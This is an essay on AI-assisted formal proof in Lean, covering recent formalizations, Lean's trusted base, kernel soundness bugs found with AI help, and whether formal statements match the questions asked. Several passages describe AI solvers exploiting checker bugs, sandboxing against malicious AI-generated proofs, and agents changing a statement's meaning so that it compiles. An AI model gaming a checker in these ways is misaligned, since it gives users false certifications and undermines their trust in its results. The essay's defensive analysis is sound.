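Finding a proof of a fixed statement is the easier task to automate, because the kernel can check whether each attempt succeeds. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes an agent, AlphaProof Nexus, that roughly follows the workflow above and was tried on open problems. A language model writes proof sketches with gaps and revises them in response to Lean's error messages. It can also pass a gap to AlphaProof, an older Google DeepMind system trained to prove statements in Lean. The agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

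The success rates are 2.5 and 8.9 percent, and they depend heavily on the choice of problems. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), which reuses the sequence conjectures, the researchers started with 2,649 conjectures and had Google's Gemini choose 500 that were interesting but not famous and looked suitable for automated proof. They then dropped eight for technical reasons. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the conjecture may be too difficult for the agent, or it may be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case there is no proof or disproof to find.

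Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 353 Erdős attempts cost 300 dollars, the total came to almost 12,000 dollars per solved problem. That is still cheap for a question that had been open for decades, and nobody had to read the failed attempts to know they had failed.

To test how much the agent's added components contribute, the study also compared the full agent with a basic loop in which a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model tries again. Two intermediate versions added either AlphaProof or an evolutionary search to the basic loop. The basic loop solved the same Erdős problems as the full agent, but it cost more on the hardest ones. This suggests that most of the ability comes from the language model and the checker, and that the additions mainly save money. Because the researchers already knew these problems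 were solvable, the comparison doesn't show how many the basic loop would have missed without that knowledge.

These results date from May 2026, and the field has moved quickly since. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI released its model Astra's solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs for all ten.

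### Translating Fermat's Last Theorem

Translating an existing proof with a model is called autoformalization. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes translating single statements, proofs, and whole theories with all the definitions they need. Translating whole theories used to take most of the time. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, is a single statement, but its formalization took 11 years because a team had to build the surrounding definitions and lemmas from scratch.

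To make such a project manageable, mathematicians write a blueprint, a plan that breaks the proof into small lemmas and records which depend on which. Models can then prove the lemmas. One team wrote a blueprint for Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest sphere packing in eight dimensions. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, an AI system called Gauss helped finish that case in five days. It also helped finish the 24-dimensional case, with over 200,000 lines of code, in two weeks. *LeanMarathon* (2026) automated more of the planning and translated seven theorems from two research papers into about 27,000 lines of Lean. A model had found the main argument of one of those papers, in ordinary language. Min and colleagues objected that human blueprints take too much expert time to scale up, and that no existing method tried to build the lower layers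 of a theory.

In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Claude model at Anthropic wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in a 129-page paper that relies on a great deal of earlier work. The Lean proof follows a later, simplified account of his argument. According to Anthropic, it has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and the agents generated about six billion tokens (word fragments) to produce it. People set occasional priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though the agents did adapt 106 files from earlier human projects.

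The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had proved and duplicated one another's work, as DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains. The Prove2Me platform solved this problem by storing every theorem statement in a shared graph of dependencies, from which each agent picks an unproved statement to work on separately. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before anyone started on it, and this exposed several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents were much worse at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

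Splitting the work this way depends on the kernel. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) quotes an interview in which Terence Tao described a Lean project with more than 20 people whose contributions he didn't have to check line by line. The same holds for agents. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, and an unreliable agent could waste time but could not add a bad proof to it.

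Checking a witness this large requires a powerful computer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community effort to formalize the same theorem, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's code. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

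### The Riemann hypothesis

The Fermat project confirmed a theorem that mathematicians had accepted for three decades, while the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis established a new one. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 Lean files with a short note but no paper. A written version would have exceeded 250,000 pages.

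Loeffler and Stoll (2025) wrote the formal statement for Mathlib, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. It predates the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose what the kernel would check. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code.

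Alpöge and Claude took months to find the proof. Checking it takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). The elementary steps fill a 61.6-gigabyte file. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written kernel accepted that file in under 28 minutes.

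Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), who tracks the work in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked it with six kernels, and all of them accepted it. The first proof a model finds can evidently be much longer than necessary. People have been slower to understand the argument. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with three AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further claims and proves none of them outright.

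### Can every proof be made formal?

These projects are evidence for what some logicians call Hilbert's thesis, that every proof mathematicians would accept can be turned into a formal one. Nesterov compares Hilbert's definition of proof with the formal definition of a computable function, which, according to the Church–Turing thesis, captures everything people informally mean by an algorithm. He knows of no serious counterexample to the Church–Turing thesis. Nobody can prove either thesis, because one side of each is an informal notion, so the support for both is a record of successful translations from informal to formal.

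For most of the past century, mathematicians rarely wrote proofs in formal systems. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in Hilbert's system, and he calls the claim that mathematics deals in completely objective truth "a convenient lie". He also points out that something possible "in principle" can be difficult in practice. John von Neumann expected turning algorithms into machine code to be low-skilled work because it is purely mechanical, but it came to occupy a large, highly skilled industry. Models have greatly weakened this practical objection. One translation that experts expected to take at least five years took 11 days.

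Accepted proofs can also contain errors, and a proof with errors has no exact formal counterpart, so the thesis has to allow for repairs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages by many authors. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, note that even the mathematicians involved believe it contains many errors, but accept it because they expect experts to be able to fix each one without substantial new mathematics. That expectation seems justified in this case, since the AI company Axiom has now produced a Lean proof of the classification, though Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who has carefully checked all the definitions it uses.

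Gödel's 1931 work on unprovable statements sets a firmer limit. Anyone who believes the axioms of a system is entitled to believe that they are consistent, since true statements can't contradict one another. Yet no consistent system that Gödel's work covers can prove its own consistency. Formalizing the argument from truth to consistency therefore requires stronger axioms, and the same problem arises for those. The thesis can hold only if different proofs may use different axioms.

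The formal version may also not be the same proof. Friedman (2026), in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification*, borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon becomes convinced that it can't. A formal proof would probably substitute the equation of the line into that of the circle and use the fact that a quadratic equation has at most two solutions. This proves the same theorem, but without the picture that convinced the person. The thesis is therefore plausible only as a claim about which theorems have formal proofs, since formal proofs don't preserve everything in the originals.

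### A proof that nobody has understood

A reader of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis learns that the hypothesis is true and can use it in other proofs. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* predicted, while the checks were still incomplete, that mathematicians would probably accept such a proof before anyone understood it.

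Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he regards this as an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every step. Lean automates the skeptic's role. A human skeptic would correct their own understanding of the subject while looking for holes in the argument, but nobody's understanding improves when software does all the checking.

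"Authority" is a slightly unfair word for this. Mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they have never read, and they usually need months of study to test that trust, but anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check on Alpöge's files. Friedman's point about learning is harder to answer, because it applies even if no one doubts the result.

Tanswell and Berg deny that a proof written by a language model can provide properly mathematical justification, even after computer verification. The dispute goes back to the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem in 1977. Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen the whole proof, so belief in the theorem rested on an experiment with a machine. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that traditional proofs also depend on somebody having calculated correctly. Tanswell and Berg accept that reliability can't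 be what matters. A randomized primality test may be less likely to err than a long written proof, but mathematicians still don't count it as a proof.

They discuss the requirement of surveyability, that a rational agent can grasp and verify the proof as a whole. A proof of seventeen million lines fails this requirement, but so does the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians widely accepted long before any computer checked it. Their own main argument is that nobody can be sure a language model has settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians. This is a good reason to distrust a model's prose, but it has much less force when people wrote the statement and a kernel checks every step, because the kernel applies the same rules whatever the model's concepts are.

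Nesterov's comparison with software suggests that a formal proof is still a proof even if nobody has read it. Nobody can look at the numbers inside a neural network and explain how it beats a grandmaster at chess, yet everyone agrees that it is a program and that it plays chess. But programmers usually want a program for what it does, while mathematicians also want the ideas in a proof, which they can reuse on other problems.

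Another proof, a draft posted on the day of Alpöge's announcement, shows that readers can understand an argument without being certain of its conclusion. According to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil published 940 pages by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, in which Masullo claims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Another expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Readers can follow Masullo's ideas and judge whether the problems are fixable, but they can't yet rely on his conclusion. They can rely on the conclusion of the Lean proof, but if a flaw in the checking software ever cast doubt on it, very few people would know the argument well enough to say whether it could be saved.

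## What must be trusted when the checker accepts

Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs, but mathematicians now wait for a checker to verify a proof before they announce the result. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), in September 2026 OpenAI put its new results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, entirely into the proof checker Lean. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had released three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

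Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), who use AI provers to verify cryptographic software, give the usual reason for trusting an accepted proof. The Lean kernel checks every proof, so "AI output cannot compromise soundness". This holds only if the kernel and everything it depends on, together called the trusted base, work correctly.

A trusted base should be small enough for people to examine, and nobody should have to rely on a single implementation of it. The principle that a small, independent program should be able to recheck any proof is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who built one of the first proof-checking systems in the late 1960s. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains Lean's design using this principle. Another program can check the finished proof terms without the tactics, notation or editing tools used to write them.

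### Inside Lean's trusted base

If the rules of Lean's logic were inconsistent, even a perfect kernel would accept proofs of false statements. Logicians have shown that the rules are consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent when infinitely many inaccessible cardinals are added. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Few set theorists expect a contradiction in this extended theory, but nobody can rule one out without assuming something stronger. Even if the rules are consistent, the kernel's code must also apply them correctly.

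A proof may also use axioms, and Lean lets anyone add one:

```
axiom wishful : ∀ n : Nat, n = n + 1
theorem two_is_three : 2 = 3 := wishful 2
```

The kernel correctly accepts this theorem because it follows from the axiom. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third, the axiom of choice, provides an element of any nonempty collection. The placeholder "sorry" is also an axiom, and it lets the author assume whatever they have not yet proved.

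Imported definitions matter as much as axioms. If a library's definition of prime numbers included 9, Lean would correctly accept proofs of strange theorems about primes, and no kernel could detect the mistake. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the official Lean Language Reference, a check can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended.

Some proofs involve heavy calculation. Lean's kernel can work through it step by step, or Lean can run it as compiled code, which is much faster, and record the result as an axiom. Using compiled code means also trusting the compiler and every faster replacement that a programmer has supplied for a function, since a replacement might not always agree with the function's definition.

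Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled version could return a different result from its definition. The security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Two different results for the same expression are a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The company used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor showed the proof as correct. The kernel had worked correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

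The kernel also relies on memory management, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, an operating system and a processor to work correctly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* reports a memory fault that could lead to a proof of a false statement on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. People who check very large proofs have such machines, and Buzzard needed 500 gigabytes for the Fermat proof. The same release required a newer version of the arithmetic library because older ones could produce wrong results in rare cases. As *who watches the watchers* describes, an AI agent found another memory fault during a weekend of automated testing, and that fault was present in every version of Lean up to then.

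### Honest and malicious proofs

How carefully a user needs to check a proof depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if its author is trying to produce a valid proof, even if the attempt contains many mistakes. It calls code malicious if the code is designed to trick the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and it includes unreviewed AI output in this category.

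This classification makes sense even for a model with no tendency to deceive. A mathematician's mistakes are more or less random, so they will hardly ever trigger a bug in the kernel. A model may instead try thousands of variants and keep whichever one the kernel accepts. If the statement is false, this search can succeed only through a bug, so every success is an exploit, even if nothing in the model resembles a plan to cheat. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines carefully enough to rule this out. Soundness has always required the stricter standard.

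### From editor marks to comparator

Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it. They rule out an unfinished proof of that theorem and errors caused by accidental bugs in tactics. But they also appear beside a theorem named two_is_three and a theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma.

The command #print axioms exposes both problems. For two_is_three it lists wishful, and for the theorem with the unfinished lemma it lists sorryAx, the axiom behind "sorry". For Trail of Bits' proof it lists an axiom with "native" in its name, which indicates compiled evaluation. A user who sees only the three standard axioms has ruled out all of these. But tactics are programs with access to Lean's internals, and a maliciously written one can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel.

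The tool lean4checker catches such theorems by reading the stored proofs and running them through the kernel again. It assumes the stored files are well formed, so a skilled attacker can still craft a file that misleads it. Tactics also run while Lean builds a project, so a malicious proof can tamper with the computer before any checking begins.

With Comparator, the tool that the guide calls the "gold standard", the person asking writes a challenge file that contains the statement, with "sorry" in place of a proof. The solver submits a second file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds the solver's file in a sandbox, which should keep the code from reaching the rest of the system, and exports the proof as plain data. It then checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.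 In the mode meant for malicious proofs, several separately written kernels must all accept the proof. Proofs that use compiled evaluation can't pass, because the outside kernels have no access to Lean's compiler.

A user must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, that no invalid proof can pass every kernel, and that the challenge file correctly expresses what its author meant. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, adds the operating system and the hardware to this list. It also warns users not to compile the solver's file beforehand, because that file could rewrite the challenge.

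Challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in need extra care. In the documentation's example, which dates from before the proof of November 2026, the solver must decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. A solver could define its answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and correctly prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation requires someone or something else to check the definition as well.

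### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026 a search assisted by an AI model found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant. On 22 July Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol's help. The bug could make the kernel accept any statement, but only if hostile code ran in the same process. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* notes that such code could already defeat the check in cruder ways, and that comparator was not vulnerable.

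The next bug also got past comparator. It came to light through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published on 25 July. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, the steps give 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The "disproof" was produced with AI assistance and contained no placeholders. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

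On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction. The same trick could therefore also prove the conjecture, so the disproof showed nothing about it. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after his report and released it the same day.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length a postmortem that Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published on 1 August. The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which Lean users use to define things like lists and trees. The kernel omitted a check for some nested definitions. Lean's front end, which processes what people normally write, does perform that check, so a mathematician working in the usual way could not have hit the bug by accident. De Moura classes it as a mistake in the program, not in the logic behind it.

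Nanoda did perform the missing check, but it had an unrelated fault elsewhere in its code. Jeremy Chen had reported that fault, and the latest version no longer contained it. Kumar's proof exploited both faults. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like this one.

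Lawrence Paulson, one of the developers of Isabelle, discussed the affair in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He writes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle as well, and that another could appear tomorrow. The question in his title is still fair, because Isabelle's main logic constructs inductive types from simpler notions outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code normally causes the kernel to reject a proof. In Lean the corresponding code is part of the kernel, and a mistake there can cause the kernel to accept an invalid proof.

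The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists fixes for three further soundness bugs, one of which could get a false proof past comparator if the user ran only Lean's own kernel. Version 4.33.1, released eleven days later, fixed two more. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found one of them with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it, both of which nanoda rejects. The other bug was in the code that decides whether an expression is a statement or ordinary data, and the developers had to fix it in two places because another file contained a copy of that code. Nanoda, like Lean's kernel, accepted the false proof that exposed this bug.

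### Do several kernels make error negligible?

Suppose that each kernel wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If the kernels' errors are independent, two kernels will both accept one bad proof in a million, and five will all accept one in 10^15. These rates apply only to bad proofs that arrive at random.

The Collatz proof was not a random bad proof. Anyone who knows of one bug in each kernel can try to construct a single proof that exploits them all. The risk then depends on whether each kernel has a bug that a determined search could find, not on the share of bad proofs it accepts. Suppose each kernel has such a bug with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Two kernels then both have one with probability 1/4, and five kernels all have one with probability 1/32. Even with independent bugs, it would take 20 kernels to reach one in a million. The figure of 1/2 is made up, and some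 bugs can't be combined in one proof, so the real risk may be much lower. But the estimate of one in a million has no basis here.

Bugs in different kernels are not independent either. People who write a new kernel follow the same rules, struggle with the same difficult cases and often read the existing code. For example, nanoda shared the August bug with Lean's kernel. Ancestry is only a rough guide to which kernels will fail together. The manual describes the lean4lean kernel as independently developed, while Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived from Lean's own kernel and "not really an independent implementation". lean4lean shared the Collatz bug with Lean's kernel, which nanoda didn't, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean didn't have the August bug.

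In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, was running 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one of these proofs, and six accepted the same one. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs of versions of the same program, so they represent four separate programs. If each program's errors fell at random among the tests, the chance that all four would accept the same invalid proof would be less than 1 in 5,000. The tests are not a random sample, since people write them to probe known weak spots, but an attacker would probe the same spots. An AI agent wrote all of one of the four programs, vow-lean-kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the table on the same page shows that it accepts two invalid proofs.

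Lean's developers have responded with more kernels, verified kernels and fast repairs. After the Collatz bug, they promised in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* to invest in independent checkers and testing. According to a February post in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), the Arena had only five checkers. Lean now ships with five kernels. None of them accepts any of the 97 invalid proofs, but this mainly shows that they are free of bugs somebody has already thought of. Running all five over Mathlib takes less than two hours of processor time.

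Two of the five, con-leche and con-ron, are verified, meaning their developers have proved them correct. A verified kernel is worth more than another unverified one because the proof also covers bugs nobody has thought to test for. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, proved parts of that kernel correct and found a soundness bug along the way. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* presents a verified checker for the logic of Rocq (then called Coq). The work revealed that the official checker rejected some valid proofs. But the verified checker is a separate program from the kernel most Rocq users run, so it could not prevent the seven bugs of March. A correctness proof also assumes that the logic is consistent, and it usually doesn't cover the compiler, the memory or the processor.

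A user who requires several kernels to agree will sometimes have to reject a correct proof or find out which kernel is wrong. Lean4lean wrongly rejects 7 of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, including one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations that Lean's own kernel accepts. The two verified kernels give no verdict on 6.

Fast repair helps with old proofs too, because a proof is a file that anyone can check again. The repaired kernel can recheck every old proof and reject exploits that used to pass. This doesn't help somebody who acted on a false proof in the meantime. The Collatz bug was repaired an hour after Gopinathan's report, but it had been in the kernel for longer than that hour.

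For published mathematics, the developers' answer seems good enough. A false theorem would have to go undetected by every later kernel, every model that searches for bugs, and the mathematicians who try to build on it. Rubinstein ran six kernels on the shorter Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, after the summer's repairs were out, and anyone who still has doubts can run another. The answer is weaker where software acts on an acceptance at once and the solver gains by being accepted. An exploit that proves False works for every question, so a solver that found one could get any number of wrong answers certified until somebody noticed. Mixing in statements already known to be false is a precaution that takes little effort. If the checker accepts one of them, its other recent verdicts need checking again.

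## Whether the formal statement says what was asked

Even when five kernels agree, they establish only the formal statement they were given. That statement is faithful if it means the same as the original question. A kernel can't check faithfulness, because the original question is written in ordinary language and relies on unwritten conventions. The same issue arises for software specifications and for single steps of reasoning in prose, but researchers have studied it most closely in mathematics.

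Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, propose a definition that allows for differences in notation. A translation is faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the formal versions of the sentence that competent mathematicians would accept. But any two theorems are provably equivalent, because a proved statement follows from anything. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a model that should translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but writes "prime" for "odd". Both statements are theorems, so the definition would count the wrong one as faithful. Provable equivalence is useful in practice mainly because automatic provers find easy implications and fail to find hard ones.

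### Two small mistakes

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The formal statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard uses a version of this mistake on the Xena blog and notes that a mathematician who knows Lean would spot it at once.

Mohammad and Sheikh's example is the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty, closed and bounded set K of real numbers has a largest value somewhere on K. If the translator drops "nonempty", the statement becomes false, because the empty set is closed and bounded but has no point where a largest value could occur. Another translation keeps every condition and swaps two phrases in the conclusion:

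```
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x    -- intended
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x    -- swapped
```

The intended line means that a single point x does at least as well as every y. In the swapped line, x may depend on y, so choosing x = y makes the statement trivially true.

Mistakes that make a statement false do little harm if the solver has to prove it, since a sound checker will reject every attempt. They matter more if the solver may also disprove the statement. For example, if a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem omits the requirement that x, y and z be positive, the solver could "disprove" the theorem by setting all three to zero, and the checker would accept it. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are worse, because a solver may be able to prove the easier statement in one line, and every kernel will accept the proof.

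### How often models mistranslate

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean without proving them. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their own agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's library and revise its work after error messages. It produced translations that compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2 percent), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7 percent).

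Three human reviewers, working blind, then graded the 67 translations that compiled but the judges had rejected. A majority judged 54 wrong and the other 13 faithful. An expert also checked 70 translations that both judges had accepted and found 67 correct. If that rate holds for all 131 accepted translations, the agent translated about 61 percent of the statements faithfully.

Error messages helped the agent and also caused many of its mistakes. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. With error messages alone, it produced 203, of which the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. An agent can often remove an error message and get the statement to compile by changing what the statement means.

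Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had one attempt without tools, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations for 83 percent of the statements. It rejected 54 of their translations that compiled, but two other AI systems reviewed these and classified only 4 as translation errors. However, Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, and nobody examined the accepted translations. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

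Still, a judge's rejections should be less reliable as translators improve, because there are fewer real errors to reject. Suppose a judge rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 30 percent of translations are wrong, the judge correctly rejects 27 in every 100 and wrongly rejects 7, so 79 percent of its rejections are real errors. If only 1 percent are wrong, that share falls to 8 percent.

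Statements that depend on long chains of definitions are harder to translate correctly. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks, many of which need concepts that Lean's library doesn't have yet. The best systems tested correctly translated 9.8 percent of the statements and 16.7 percent of the definitions, but only 2.6 percent of some 700 items with the deepest dependencies. Most of the outputs didn't compile. These percentages are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do today. The systems were open models well behind the current best, and the model that judged whether translations were faithful had agreed with human labels on only 75 percent of statements and 80 percent of definitions in a separate test.

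Even experts can miss an error that depends on an earlier page. In one linear algebra textbook, the letter F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. A translation in ProofNet, a benchmark made by experts, covered only the complex case, and the benchmark listed it as the correct answer. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to motivate FaithAlign, a set of 460 statements and translations with the relevant surrounding text. Four experts linked phrases in the text to the matching pieces of Lean code and marked 750 of the 4,982 links as errors. GPT-6 Astra had the best score of eight models for locating errors, but it found every error in only 34.3 percent of the faulty translations. The researchers also withheld the surrounding text from another set, which left 85 translations impossible to judge. Astra recognized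 that it could not judge 28.2 percent of them. Locating every error is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so Astra may still be a good translator, but these results are a reason not to rely on it as the only reviewer.

Serious translation errors can get through when AI models do most of the reviewing. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI models had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then read the code. Meta's paper reported that 56 percent of the target statements in one book had been translated, but one of those users, Jack McCarthy, could not find a single translated statement in it without a fatal error.

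### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that broke its argument, and the other two relied on a construction that failed for the same reason. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a notice quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release.

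For the papers with Lean code, the doubt is about what the code proves. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the release that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard looked at the release again in November and estimated that around 45 percent of the papers have some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, roughly 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem.

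One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that corollary an impressive result in its own right. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, and Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published some formalizations before they were complete. He has no reason to think the remaining statements are wrong. But a "Lean" badge in a catalogue doesn't show which of a paper's theorems the code proves.

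### How much there is to read

Checking a statement means reading every definition it uses, unless somebody trustworthy has already done so. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because its definitions were already in Mathlib, which experts review. Axiom's theorem on the classification of finite simple groups takes up five lines of Lean, but the file imports over 250,000 lines that an AI system wrote. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit into no general family.

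Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The theorem lists all finite simple groups. If the definition of a sporadic group described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This argument does not rule out a definition that is too broad. If a faulty definition let in every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove but worthless.

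A statement without a proof lacks even this support. In November 2026, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because the library did not yet define some of the concepts it used.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed at some point. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that the equations can blow up, and published a paper and a Lean proof.

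The Lean theorem appears to match the official problem. Charles Fefferman's problem statement of 2000 gives solvers several options, one of which is to prove that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI proved option C, which says that for some smooth initial flow and smooth outside force, no smooth solution exists for all time. A reader comparing this option with the Lean statement has to look for conditions such as the smoothness of the force, since an infinitely strong push could produce infinite speed without revealing anything about the equations. Bastounis and colleagues criticize other aspects of OpenAI's work but accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writes that the proof unambiguously solves the problem as the institute formulated it.

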